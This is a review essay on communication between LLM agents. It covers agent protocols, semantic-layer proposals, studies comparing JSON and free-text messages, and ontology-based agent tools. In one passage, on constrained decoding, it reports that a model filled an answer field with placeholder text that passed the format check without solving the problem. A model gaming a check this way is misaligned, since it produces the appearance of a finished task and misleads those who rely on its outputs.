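None of the three methods can check whether a message is true or whether the receiver understands it correctly. Better engineering would not change that, because a validator receives only the message and the schema. Checking either one requires more information, such as a record of the goods or evidence of how the receiver acts on the message. Only experiments can show whether strict formats make the content more or less accurate.

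### What 18 protocols leave to developers

Yuan and colleagues compared 18 protocols on three layers. The communication layer delivers messages, the syntactic layer fixes their form, and the semantic layer is supposed to ensure that both sides understand them in the same way. They scored three features in each layer, with full, partial or no support. For the semantic layer, the features were:

- clarification, meaning a way to ask about an ambiguous request
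- context alignment, meaning a way to keep both sides working from the same background and the same use of terms
- verification, meaning a check that an action or result matches what the sender intended

Twelve of the 18 protocols got full marks for schemas and eight for context alignment, but only three (A2A, Agora and PXP) did for clarification. Few got full marks for verification, and A2A got only a partial mark. Yuan and colleagues conclude that developers have to fill the gaps with prompts and custom code. Two organisations can therefore use the same protocol and still handle an ambiguous request differently, and nothing in the protocol would reveal the difference.

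The table's overall pattern is believable, but the individual marks are rough. Yuan and colleagues read specifications rather than testing software, and they present the table as an interpretation, not a ranking. One of the 18 entries, CrowdES, has no support in any of the nine columns, not even transport, so it is an odd inclusion in a comparison of protocols.

The marks for clarification are also hard to reconcile with the current specifications. A2A gets full marks because a remote agent can pause a task and ask a question. MCP gets none, although a server under the July 2026 version can answer a tool call with "input required" and send a question with a schema for the reply. Both protocols provide a way to ask, but the model behind the agent has to notice that "Springfield" is ambiguous and decide to ask, because neither protocol detects ambiguity or requires an agent to ask about ambiguity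 it has noticed.

### A proposed layer for meaning

Fleming and colleagues, who work at Cisco, want to move this task into the protocol. They propose two new layers on top of today's web standards for what they and others call an Internet of Agents. The lower one would standardise envelopes, message sequences and a list of performatives, much as FIPA did. The upper one, the Agent Semantic Layer, would fix meaning in four steps:

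1. In a handshake, each agent lists the shared contexts it supports. A shared context is a versioned, machine-readable set of definitions, for example for travel. The agents pick one that both know and lock it for the rest of the exchange.
2. In grounding, the layer ties each part of a request to a definition. The travel context states that a flight booking needs an origin code, a destination code and a date.
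3. In validation, the layer looks for anything undefined or ambiguous and sends a formal query about it. If the request says "New York", the query asks for the destination code.
4. In larger groups, agents vote on changes to what they jointly hold true, and a change takes effect once enough of them agree.

Fleming and colleagues' own example shows how much still depends on the model. The user wants to fly "next Tuesday", and they warn earlier in the paper that an agent may guess the wrong Tuesday. The layer asks about New York but turns "next Tuesday" into 4 November 2025 without asking.

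Fleming and colleagues criticise FIPA-ACL because it could not help agents that did not already share an identical ontology. But their own handshake also requires agents to have a context in common before they can lock one, and the proposal includes no step for agents that have none. Once agents have locked a context, they may negotiate the meaning of a new term and add it, but the proposal does not specify how they would reach agreement.

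Fleming and colleagues tested grounding and validation, but not the handshake or the voting. They used 2,002 general-knowledge questions, many of them ambiguous, and 330 requests from a dataset of flight-booking dialogues. The models were Claude Sonnet and the weaker Gemma. In one set-up, the model had to guess; in another, it could first ask a question in its own words; in the third, it checked each field against a schema and sent a query for every gap. The table shows the percentage of ambiguous items that each set-up got right.

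| Task and model | Guess | Ask in own words | Check against schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Claude Sonnet | 35 | 44 | 52 |
| Questions, Gemma | 25 | 28 | 38 |
| Flights, Claude Sonnet | 0 | 67 | 72 |
| Flights, Gemma | 16 | 75 | 88 |

Fleming and colleagues emphasise the gain over guessing, which ranges from 13 to 72 percentage points. The gain over asking in ordinary language, which is the fairer comparison, is 5 to 13 points. On flight requests where the choice of airline was not ambiguous, the schema check scored 66 percent with Claude Sonnet, against 33 percent for asking in ordinary language, and it needed one model call per request instead of about two.

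A further test with Claude Sonnet separated the effect of the definitions from that of the procedure by keeping the same steps but removing the list of possible values. Accuracy on the questions fell from 51 to 35 percent, close to the 33 percent expected from guessing, while accuracy on the ambiguous flight requests stayed at 72 percent. The model could notice that a user had not named an airline without seeing a list of airlines, so a fixed routine of checking every field was enough. The list that helped on the questions gave the model the possible readings of each one, and outside a test somebody would have to write those down beforehand.

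The test also favoured asking, because a program that knew the right answer replied to every query and was never vague or mistaken. Each set-up ran only once. No second language model took part, so the test could not show whether two agents that lock the same context also understand it the same way.

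## Does a fixed message format reduce errors?

The evidence so far doesn't show that a fixed message format reliably reduces errors. Three studies from 2026 gave teams of agents the same tasks with free-text and with structured messages. In all three, free text scored higher on average, at least until someone tuned the agents' instructions. The size and even the direction of the difference depended on the model and on how the software handled malformed messages. Part of the explanation, according to research on single models, is that a model sometimes gives a worse answer when it has to write JSON while working the answer out.

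### Relaying coded messages

*CypherMAS* (Kostromin, Sakhovskiy and Budennyy, 2026) introduces a task in which communication is almost the only difficulty. Each agent holds a coded message that it can't read and a decoder that works on only one other agent's message. It knows which agent has the decoder it needs and can see a map of the network, but it can write only to its direct neighbours. Its message therefore has to be relayed to the right agent, and the decoded text relayed back. All agents do this at once, so each also relays and decodes messages for others.

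Suppose Carol has the decoder for Bob's message, and Alice relays messages between them. In the structured mode, Bob sends Alice a message of type "forward", with fields for the coded text, its owner (Bob) and the target (Carol). In the free-text mode, Bob sends Alice a short note asking her to pass the coded text to Carol, have it decoded and send back the result. Both modes use the same sending tool, so even free text is wrapped in a small structure with a field for the receiver, much as in A2A.

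Kostromin and colleagues tested eleven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with 4 billion to 753 billion parameters. They ran each setting three times on four kinds of network: a chain, a ring, a star with one central agent, and a bipartite network, where agents in each of two groups can write only to the other group. With 25 agents, free text raised the average success rate of seven models and lowered that of four. Two of those four, OpenAI's gpt-oss models, nearly always failed in both modes, so their small declines are weak evidence against free text.

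The table shows the percentage of agents that recovered their message in some of the cases with large differences.

| Model | Network | Structured | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | chain | 55 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | ring | 69 | 99 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | star | 1 | 48 |
| Gemma4-31B | ring | 89 | 77 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | star | 100 | 85 |

Three runs are few for results that vary this much. Gemma4-31B's 12-point loss on the ring is smaller than the standard deviation of its free-text runs (15 points), so it may be chance. When Kostromin and colleagues ran four of the models ten times, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's 12-point gain from free text on the star became a 9-point loss. Qwen3.8-27B's 41-point gain on the chain is much harder to attribute to chance, because the standard deviations there were only 8 and 4 points. The older Qwen3.6-27B, which is the same size, scored about the same either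 way on that chain (36 and 37 percent), so the effect of a format may differ greatly between versions of a model.

Kostromin and colleagues suggest that weak models did better with free text on the star and bipartite networks because a single request can contain the whole route. In his free-text note, Bob tells Alice that he wants the result back. His structured message has no field for this, so Alice has to rely on her general instructions. A schema's designers decide what a message can leave out, and a weak model may not infer the missing information.

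Neither mode consistently used fewer messages. A complete run on the 25-agent chain takes at least 624 messages. GLM-5.2 sent 1,248 in the structured mode, 45 percent of them duplicates, and 573 in free text, which is below the minimum because one agent failed in each run. Qwen3.6-27B sent more in free text, with 1,156 messages compared with 549 in the structured mode. Kostromin and colleagues think its wordier requests led to rounds of confirmation.

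The structured mode clearly made failures easier to diagnose. A program could read the owner and target of every message, compare its path with the shortest route and classify each failure without interpreting any prose. On the chain, 65 percent of the agents running on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B failed because their coded message got lost on the way to the decoder. On the star, 92 percent of gpt-oss-20b's messages were requests that the receiver never acted on. Kostromin and colleagues traced this to the model's inability to send several messages in one turn, so it answered one request and dropped the rest. An overall success rate near zero would not have distinguished these two faults.

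The task is unambiguous. A coded text is either copied correctly or not, the right route is known in advance, and no term has two meanings, unlike "stable" in the substation example. CypherMAS therefore tests whether agents can carry out a known procedure in either form. It can't show whether structured messages reduce errors of meaning, and Kostromin and colleagues limit their results to controlled routing.

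### A pipeline that passed on broken JSON

Plain text also did much better than JSON in a test of a small model on a home computer. In *Two Calls Beat Five Agents*, Prajapati and Mohite (2026) ran a pipeline of five roles on Qwen2.5-7B, a model from 2024. A refiner described the task, a planner listed the steps, a worker solved the task, a checker looked for mistakes and a judge wrote the final answer. The pipeline solved 45 percent of the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K when the roles exchanged JSON messages and 82 percent when they used plain text. A single call to the same model solved 75 percent. On programming tasks, the pipeline scored 56 percent with JSON and 82 percent with plain text, but a single call scored 96 percent.

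The failure began with format errors. According to Prajapati and Mohite, the model produced malformed JSON 30 to 40 percent of the time, with missing brackets, cut-off text or remarks outside the JSON object. When the software could not parse a message, it passed the raw text to the next role. That role then had to produce valid JSON from a mix of JSON fragments and bits of reasoning, often without the context of the original question. By the third or fourth role, the work had drifted far from the original problem.

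If each of the four handoffs between the five roles independently produces a malformed message in 30 to 40 percent of cases, only about 13 to 24 percent of problems get through without one (0.6⁴ to 0.7⁴). The pipeline still solved 45 percent of problems, so the later roles must often have coped with malformed messages.

Schema validation with retries would have prevented this cascade by catching the first malformed message before it reached the planner, and constrained decoding would have prevented most malformed messages in the first place. The 45 percent figure therefore comes from asking for JSON without enforcing it, on a model that is bad at writing it.

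Prajapati and Mohite also rewrote the prompts of all five roles for the plain-text version, although they write that they changed only the communication format. The wording may matter a lot, since two versions of a single call, with no pipeline, scored 75.0 and 85.4 percent on the same 500 problems, presumably because their prompts differed. The JSON pipeline used 8,688 tokens per problem, compared with 3,098 for the plain-text one, and the context held only 4,096 tokens at a time, so the later roles may have run out of room. The JSON version also ran on 200 mathematics problems and the plain-text version on 500. This matters less than the other differences unless the 200 problems happened to be harder, because sampling error is only about 8 points either way on a difference of 37 points.

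The plain text also had some structure, because the new prompts asked for numbered steps and labelled sections. This format resembles the simple template that did at least as well as free text in Wang and colleagues' handoff experiment. A small model may handle headings much better than brackets and escape characters.

### Larger gains from a lower start

In *MAS-PromptBench*, Bai and Shi (2026) held more constant, comparing three message formats while keeping the tasks, roles and scoring the same. In one of their examples, an agent reports whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. In the free-text format, the agent explains that both were American. The semi-structured message presents the same facts under labels such as status, evidence and confidence. The structured message puts them into JSON, with some values drawn from a fixed set.

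Bai and Shi tested the formats on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The agents ran on Qwen3.5-9B with its thinking mode (hidden reasoning before the visible output) switched off. Bai and Shi organised the team in four ways, so each format has eight scores across the two benchmarks.

Bai and Shi then used two programs to improve the agents' instructions. MAS-GEPA has a larger model read the records of failed attempts and rewrite one agent's instructions at a time. MAS-MIPRO tests combinations of new instructions and worked examples. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

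| | Free text | Semi-structured | Structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 21.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
| After MAS-GEPA | 22.8 | 21.0 | 22.1 |
| After MAS-MIPRO | 21.3 | 23.4 | 24.1 |

Bai and Shi emphasise the gains from tuning, which grow with the amount of structure: 1.6, 2.4 and 4.3 points with MAS-GEPA, and 0.1, 4.8 and 6.3 with MAS-MIPRO. But a format that starts with a lower score has more room to improve. With MAS-GEPA, structured messages gained more than twice as much as free text and still finished slightly behind it. The final score is therefore more useful for choosing a format, and it was highest for free text with MAS-GEPA and for JSON with MAS-MIPRO.

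JSON's lead of almost 3 points over free text after MAS-MIPRO also depends heavily on one of the eight scores. In the team where all agents write to each other, accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 28 to 48 percent. Without that score, the lead shrinks to about 1 point. Scores on the programming problems move in steps of two points, which suggests that there were only 50 problems, so a single one can change a score by as much as some of the differences between formats.

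In one of the four teams, the agents never communicate. They work on the same question separately, and their majority answer is the team's answer. Before tuning, this team scored 28 percent on HotpotQA with free text, 20 percent with the semi-structured format and 22 percent with JSON. Miscommunication between agents can't explain the drop, so it is due either to chance or to having to write in the format.

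### Does writing in a format make a model reason worse?

This question has been disputed since 2024, when Tam, Wu and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that models reasoned significantly worse when they had to answer in formats such as JSON or XML, and that stricter formats generally did more damage. Kurt disputed their evaluations that November in *Say What You Mean*, a reply published by .txt, a company that sells tools for structured output. Both pieces concern models that are now old.

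The most thorough later test, *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), gave ten models problems in mathematics, science and logic, and compared free-form answers with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. All six open-weight models did worse on average with a format. Of 144 comparisons, 72 showed a significant loss and only 4 a significant gain.

Lee and colleagues also separated the effect of asking for a format in the prompt from that of enforcing it through constrained decoding. Most of the loss came from asking, although many researchers had blamed constrained decoding. Asking for the format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6. A probable reason is that models tend to write less when they have to fill in a format. Answers changed from right to wrong most often where the format had changed their length most.

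Across the open-weight models, constrained decoding raised the share of well-formed answers from 55.7 to 92.2 percent, but accuracy fell from 57.3 to 55.7 percent. Free-form answers were 61.5 percent accurate. Enforcing the format therefore removed most format errors without reducing wrong answers. In an extreme case, GPT-5.4-nano scored 59 points lower on mathematics when its output was constrained to an XML grammar. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", which passed the format check.

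Without constrained decoding, the commercial models Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano all did slightly better with a format than without one, while the older GPT-5-nano lost 5.2 points. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether the better results come from special training or general ability, because the companies don't publish how they trained the models.

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) at first seems to contradict the result for Haiku 4.5, but its schema was much more demanding. It required the model to restate the problem, list the known values, describe an approach, and verify each step, all in nested JSON fields. On 100 difficult mathematics problems, Haiku's accuracy fell from 88.7 percent with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 52.5 percent with this schema. Accuracy was 80.7 percent with a control prompt that asked for the same content in prose, so the extra content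 explains only 8 of the 36 points lost.

Most of the remaining drop in Haiku's accuracy came from the token limit, since half of its JSON answers reached 2,048 tokens and were cut off. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192 tokens, accuracy recovered to 84.0 percent. With a small schema that had one field for reasoning, Haiku scored 90.3 percent, slightly more than without any format, which agrees with Lee and colleagues. GPT-4o-mini, however, fell from 62.3 to 34.3 percent with the large schema even though none of its answers were cut off, and a higher limit did not help.

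Fan argues that a strong model has enough spare capacity to write JSON and reason at the same time, while a model near its limit doesn't. The main evidence about strong models is that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89 percent with and without JSON. But when Fan later reran the large schema, Sonnet scored 60 and 63 percent, down from 93 percent in an earlier run, while its results in the other conditions stayed the same. Fan blames a change in how the provider served the model. That is possible, but the change would have to have affected only the longest schema, so writing JSON may still reduce Sonnet's accuracy.

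Fan also tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, on 133 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. Accuracy fell from 96.2 to 91.0 percent with JSON. Opus solved ten problems only in free form and three only in JSON, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.09). On 198 graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by 4.0 points, which was also not significant. Pooling the two tests gives p = 0.024, but Fan decided to pool them after seeing the results. On 500 extremely hard mathematics problems, the difference disappeared. Fan argues that a format can't do much harm on problems the model would fail anyway. This may be right, but a theory that predicts small effects on both easy and very hard problems is difficult to refute.

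Some of the losses in earlier research may also come from careless comparisons. Fan cites a causal analysis led by Yuan (not the Yuan who led the survey of 18 protocols) that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

Stronger models than Opus 4.7 have since come out, and there seems to be no controlled comparison of structured and free-form output on any of them. CypherMAS also excluded proprietary frontier models, partly because its long runs would have required many paid calls. It is therefore uncertain whether the best current agents still perform worse when they write JSON, although the trend from older to newer commercial models suggests that any loss would be small on most tasks.

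### What predicts help or harm

The best predictor of how a fixed format affects accuracy is whether the model can finish reasoning before it has to write the structure. Lee and colleagues had open-weight models answer freely, then convert the answer to the required format in a second call. This significantly raised accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in 2. Thinking mode had a similar effect, with 43 improvements and 11 losses, but did not help with writing tasks. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing both steps in one call. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, and constrained decoding starts after that token.

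Requiring a model to produce a formatted message without reasoning first can sharply reduce accuracy. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to reply with only a tool call, it solved 10 percent of the difficult mathematics problems, compared with 60 percent in free form. Agents often send their messages through tool calls, so they can have the same problem if they have no thinking phase or earlier text in which to work out what the message should contain.

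The contents of the schema also matter. GPT-4o solved 56 percent of Fan's problems in free form, but only 17 percent with a schema that had room only for the answer. Adding a field for reasoning raised this to 59 percent, while the large schema yielded 42 percent. Since accuracy fell with both too few and too many fields, the drop is hard to attribute to JSON itself. In messages between agents, the equivalent of the reasoning field might be a field for explaining why an order differs from the usual one.

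Structure can improve reasoning if it suits the problem. In *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026), models first wrote down a graph of which causal directions were settled and which were still open, then drew conclusions about cause and effect. With Qwen3.6-27B, this raised the F1 score, a measure out of 100 that reflects both false alarms and missed cases, from 75.9 to 85.7. A prompt that was worded in terms of such graphs but didn't require one scored 74.5, so the written graph itself seems to have helped. A two-step version in prose did worse than the baseline. Lee and colleagues found a similar benefit on logic puzzles, where GPT-5.4-nano and Grok 4.1 Fast gained 4 to 13 points in most formats, apparently because following the template made them work through the constraints more carefully.

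A format can also change answers to questions that have no wrong answer. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) tested models on choosing one item from a large set, such as naming a tree, first in prose and then in a data format. The average rarity of their answers fell from 1.80 bits in prose to 1.58 in the data format, where an answer that half of the models give counts as 1 bit and one that a quarter give counts as 2. Only six individual models changed significantly, all towards the most common answer. Asking several agents for independent suggestions in JSON may therefore produce fewer different ones.

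The value of a fixed format also depends on what reads the message. If ordinary software has to act on it, as in a payment, the message can't be free text, and a small loss of accuracy may be acceptable. Designers can limit that loss by using a small schema, letting the agent reason before it writes the message, and rejecting malformed messages. If the reader is another language model, a fixed format needs some other benefit, such as making failures traceable or forcing the sender to state something that prose tends to leave out.

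## Do shared definitions help beyond a fixed format?

The most direct test so far suggests that a shared vocabulary makes agents' records much more uniform but doesn't by itself lead to correct decisions. *Ontology-Governed Epistemic Authorization in Heterogeneous LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Shan, Zhang and Liu, 2026) uses 24 invented cases about choosing a promoter, a stretch of DNA that controls how much of a protein a cell makes. Each case pairs a record of evidence with a written policy that gives the correct action.

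### A closed vocabulary without a policy

One language model, Kimi, read the evidence and recorded five attributes, such as how toxic the protein is and how hard it is to fold. For each case, it did this three times with the ontology's full list of permitted values, three times with part of the list, and three times in free form.

Shan and colleagues report three measures, shown in the table as percentages. State agreement is the average share of the five attributes whose recorded values agree, presumably with the correct values for the case, although the paper doesn't specify this. Schema violations are attributes with a value the schema doesn't permit. Consistency is the share of cases in which all three runs gave identical results.

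| Vocabulary | State agreement | Schema violations | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 98.9 | 0 | 95.8 |
| Partial | 92.5 | 40.0 | 100 |
| Free form | 77.2 | 96.1 | 83.3 |

Each agreement figure is calculated from 360 values (24 cases, three runs, five attributes). The closed vocabulary therefore cut disagreeing values from 82 to 4, or by about 95 percent. Shan and colleagues describe this as less semantic drift, but they measured how far the recorded values departed from the expected ones at a single step, not how a term's meaning changes over a series of messages.

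The free-form result may also be better than it looks. 96.1 percent of the values broke the schema and 77.2 percent agreed, so at least 73 percent broke the schema but still agreed. The scoring must have accepted different wordings of the same value, and the paper doesn't explain how. Some of the 82 disagreements may be paraphrases that the scoring missed. The partial vocabulary gave the same result in every run but still disagreed on 7.5 percent of values, so a model can make the same mistakes in every run.

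In the second part of the experiment, the model or an ordinary program had to choose the action that the policy prescribes. Shan and colleagues ran the model five times on each case and also counted "over-strengthening", which seems to mean choosing a stronger action than the policy supports.

| Who decided, and from what | Correct action (%) | Over-strengthening (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model, raw evidence, no policy | 25.8 | 55.0 |
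| Model, structured state, no policy | 24.2 | 30.8 |
| Model, full policy | 100 | 0 |
| Ordinary program, full policy | 100 | 0 |

Putting the evidence into agreed terms did not help the model find the correct action, though it made overly strong actions less common. Stating the policy solved the problem completely. The test's design partly explains this result, because no model can know which action an unstated policy prefers. But agents in practice also need stated rules, because an ontology defines the terms of a rule without supplying the rule itself. For example, a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent can agree that a price of 100 euros excludes tax and still disagree about whether an order of that size needs a manager's approval.

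Definitions and instructions are not always easy to tell apart. In the substation example, the definition that might have prevented the second blackout was "within operating limits, not cleared for full load", and its second half is close to an instruction.

Shan and colleagues advise developers to have a program execute the policy instead of asking a model to apply it. Their results don't support that advice, since the model also got every case right once it had the policy. A program may still work better for longer policies or weaker models, but they tested neither.

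### Three models with one vocabulary

Different models can use the same vocabulary and still disagree. In a further test, Shan and colleagues had Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi read the same 36 security advisories, with identical prompts and the same five fields. The models disagreed on 27 of the 180 fields, spread across 18 of the 36 cases. Some disagreement was likely, because 24 of the cases had missing or conflicting evidence. The models mostly had to judge whether the evidence was sufficient, and a list of permitted values doesn't specify how much evidence each value requires.

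In one case, the field was exploit maturity, meaning how far attackers have got in using a security flaw. Two models recorded "confirmed" and the third recorded "unknown". With a majority vote, the field would be set to "confirmed", and the policy would then require an immediate patch. But according to the benchmark, the evidence conflicts and the system should hold off.

Shan and colleagues propose writing "conflicting" whenever the models differ. A program then fills each unresolved field with every permitted value in turn and applies the policy each time. It acts only if the policy always gives the same action. Here the policy gave three different ones, so the program abstained.

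This rule authorised none of the 12 actions it should have withheld, while the majority vote authorised one. A difference of one case can't show that the new rule is safer than the vote. The contrast is clearer with a rule that lets any definite value override "unknown", which authorised 6 of the 12. But the new rule decided only 17 of the 24 cases that had a clear answer, compared with 20 for the vote.

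The labels "unknown" and "conflicting" helped only when a program checked them and acted on the result. In a separate set of 48 cases, a system that recorded the labels without this check answered all 24 questions it should have declined, but declined all 24 once the check was added. The answer key was based on the same policy that the check applies, so a perfect score mainly shows that the software works as designed.

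### Removing the definitions from a working system

Shan and colleagues varied the list of permitted terms but not their definitions. *Ontology-Guided Multi-Agent Extraction of Evaluation Objects from Academic Review Texts* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing definitions. Its system reads Chinese reviews in library and information science, finds what each review evaluates, such as a theory, a database or an institution, and assigns each item to one of 59 types. One agent collects candidates, a second classifies them and a third reviews the result, all on the same DeepSeek model.

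The ontology has definitions and rules for telling similar types apart. For example, it defines a methodology as an overall approach to research, a method as a reusable procedure, and a technique as a specific operation. Chen and colleagues removed these definitions and rules but kept the list of types, then ran both versions with and without the three-agent workflow. The table compares the four systems on 200 reviews. Type accuracy is the percentage of found items that were given the correct type, and the strict F1 score also requires the system to find the right items.

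| System | Type accuracy | Strict F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Three agents, with definitions | 91.4 | 79.8 |
| Three agents, without definitions | 73.6 | 56.6 |
| One prompt, with definitions | 78.9 | 57.4 |
| One prompt, without definitions | 71.5 | 53.5 |

Confusion among methodologies, methods and techniques fell from 25.9 to 4.1 percent when the three agents had the definitions. As one would hope, the largest improvement came where the terms were hardest to separate.

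The reference answers are a serious problem, though. Chen and colleagues produced them by running the full system and then having a second DeepSeek model correct the output with the same ontology, so the full system is graded against a revised copy of its own work. This may explain why the definitions added 23 points of strict F1 with three agents but only 4 with a single prompt. The 7-point gain in type accuracy with a single prompt is probably a more realistic estimate of the definitions' effect, though it too was measured against answers that follow the ontology's rules.

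Two people checked 388 of the 25,859 items in the reference set. Each agreed more closely with the reference answers (a kappa of about 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement) than with the other person (0.83). That could happen if they saw the reference answers and tended to accept them. Checking items already in the set also can't reveal items that the system missed.

### Definitions or just information?

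An ontology gives an agent both information and structure, so a fair test has to separate their effects. Tuan and Sanyal (2026) tried to do this in *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems*. They gave agents 50 tasks from finance, healthcare and insurance, including Vietnamese banking and insurance. The agents had either no background material, about 2,000 tokens of plain text, or a structured ontology of about 3,000 tokens drawn from the same documents as the text. The study ran each task three times on each of three models, under these three conditions and a fourth described below, for a total of 1,800 runs.

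With the main model, Claude Sonnet 4, the average score was 0.58 without background material, 0.77 with the ontology and 0.83 with plain text. The ontology and plain text did not differ significantly on any of the four measures. With another model, Gemma 4, the ontology did significantly better than plain text on one measure, how well the answer suited the agent's role in the company.

The information clearly helped the agents, but there is little sign that they needed it as an ontology. The test favoured background material of either kind, because the correct answers came from the ontology and the judge, a language model (again Claude Sonnet 4), scored agents against those answers. Tuan and Sanyal point out that the plain text was unusually well organised, so an ontology might do better when compared with a real company's scattered documents.

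The ontology helped most in the two Vietnamese industries, where the models had the least prior knowledge. Scores rose by 0.29 in banking and 0.28 in insurance, compared with an average of 0.12 in the three English-language industries. This is encouraging for messages between companies, where the risky terms are often private conventions that a model can't have learned.

The ontology seemed to make results worse for some well-known terms. The fourth condition helps show which of these losses are real, because agents had the same ontology and the only addition was a quality check that did not change the answer.

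| Topic | No material | Plain text | Ontology | Ontology again, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of payment-card security | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| Combined ratio (insurance) | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Persistency and lapse (insurance) | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

Most of the drop on payment-card security disappeared when the same material was tested again, so it may have been chance. The drops on the two insurance topics persisted. Tuan and Sanyal suspect that the added text keeps the model from using what it already knows. But plain text raised scores on the same two topics, so the structured format or its greater length is a more likely cause than the information itself. Irrelevant background material can also mislead a model. In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026), removing hints about flaws in a dataset sometimes raised accuracy, because some hints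 did not apply to the question.

### Reading an ontology and having to use it

Data-lake agents provide evidence on whether an agent uses definitions that are merely available. A data lake is a large store of files that follow no common schema, so the same quantity may have different names in different files. In *OGDA* (Zhang, Tsang and colleagues, 2026), agents build an ontology that describes the fields in each file and links fields with the same meaning to shared concepts. An agent must then read the description of a file's fields before opening the file.

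They tested the system on 104 tasks that draw on about 1,700 files. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the average scores out of 100 were:

- 56.4 for an ordinary agent without an ontology
- 60.9 for an ordinary agent that could look things up in the ontology
- 68.3 for the full system without the shared concepts and links
- 73.0 for the full system

Shared concepts therefore added 4.7 points. Access to the ontology raised an ordinary agent's score by 4.5 points, and the full system scored another 12.1 points higher. Zhang, Tsang and colleagues attribute those 12.1 points to the rule that agents must consult the ontology. But that comparison also replaced the whole agent, so other differences between the two programs may have contributed. The 4.7-point gap is about five tasks, and the scores come without margins of error.

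On a second benchmark, enforcing the procedure did not improve the score when the ontology contained little information. The researchers kept the full procedure but gave the agent an ontology with only column headers and data types. That agent scored 11.6, compared with 11.7 for an ordinary agent and 17.1 for the full system. Its ontology also lacked the links between files and the notes from earlier exploration, so the difference can't be attributed to the definitions alone.

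### Compiling an ontology into tools

Developers can also build the ontology into the tools an agent uses, so that an invalid action fails. *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents* (Zhou, Butler and colleagues, 2026) does this for a database of chemical syntheses. A language model reads the ontology and writes a function for each kind of entry, such as a temperature or a step in a synthesis. Another agent turns the functions into Model Context Protocol tools. The agent that reads research papers can add to the database only through these tools, which check types, units and required fields before writing anything.

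In one example, a paper states that a mixture was "heated at 120 C for 12 h". The exchange then runs as follows:

1. The agent calls the temperature tool with the value 120 and the unit "C".
2. The tool rejects the call, because the ontology doesn't permit "C", and returns the permitted units, "degree Celsius" and "kelvin".
3. The agent tries again with "degree Celsius", and the tool creates the entry.

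As with other retries after a failed check, the tool can't verify that the correction is right. If the agent had chosen "kelvin", the entry would have passed the check with a temperature of about −153 degrees Celsius.

Zhou, Butler and colleagues measured the effect by switching off the error messages and checks and rerunning the system on the same 30 papers. The F1 score for synthesis steps fell from 84.3 to 57.2, while the scores for the other three kinds of information changed by at most 1.2 points. The checks covered problems such as missing fields, gaps in step numbering and invalid units. Most of these are format errors, and the scoring counted only entries that a fixed database query could retrieve. The experiment therefore supports enforcing a schema during the work, but it provides little evidence that the agent understood the chemistry better.

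Even in software, defining something doesn't guarantee that actions will take the definition into account. *Toward Effective and Reliable LLM Agents via Dynamic Ontology* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel-planning agent that could reach its data only through functions built from an ontology. At first, the ontology described hotels by price and room type but not by minimum stay or maximum occupancy, so the agent could choose a cheap hotel that was too small for the group. Adding the two fields wasn't enough, because the function that selects hotels didn't use them. The developers' system then added two filters to the function so that it kept only hotels that suited the group's size and length of stay.

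Tools of this kind can also settle which object a name refers to. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a production line where "TT-4201", "%IW64" and "ReflowZone4" are three names for one temperature sensor. In its experiment, tools whose parameters came from an ontology reduced invented inputs to zero. If a tool accepts only names in the ontology, this result is nearly automatic, but the tool would still accept the name of the wrong sensor.

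### What these experiments measure

Very little of this evidence concerns one agent misunderstanding another. The table sorts the experiments by what they test.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues, 24 cases | list of permitted values; policy | labels in a shared record; one model's decisions |
| Chen and colleagues | definitions and rules for similar types | labels in a pipeline |
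| Tuan and Sanyal | no material, plain text or ontology | one agent's knowledge |
| Zhang, Tsang and colleagues | shared concepts; duty to consult them | one agent's knowledge of its data |
| Zhou, Butler and colleagues | error messages from tools | one agent's entries in a database |

Chen and colleagues' agents pass records to each other and could misunderstand them, but the study scores only the final labels, and a wrong label may come from any of the three stages. In Shan and colleagues' test, three models read the same advisories but never each other's messages. Sun and colleagues' handoff experiments had a real sender and receiver, but every receiver had the same instructions on what the stop label meant. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) tests whether agents agree, but only on individual terms rather than whole messages.

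### The missing comparison

A direct test would keep the fields and the information the same and vary only whether the agents have definitions. For the order "price: 100, currency: EUR", the buyer's agent could be told to quote prices before tax, and the supplier's agent could then write the invoice. At a 20 percent tax rate, the correct total is 120 euros, and a total of 100 euros would show that the supplier's agent thought the price included tax.

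The experiment needs three versions with identical messages:

1. Both agents have the schema, along with unrelated text of the same length as the material in the other versions.
2. Both agents also have the sentence "prices exclude tax", somewhere in a page of general company information.
3. Both agents have the same sentence as the definition of the price field.

Comparing the first two versions shows how much the information helps, and comparing the last two shows how much presenting it as a definition adds. Tuan and Sanyal's test came close to the second comparison but did not control for length. All versions should include the same policy on how to write invoices. Otherwise, a missing rule could look like a misunderstanding, as in Shan and colleagues' experiment.

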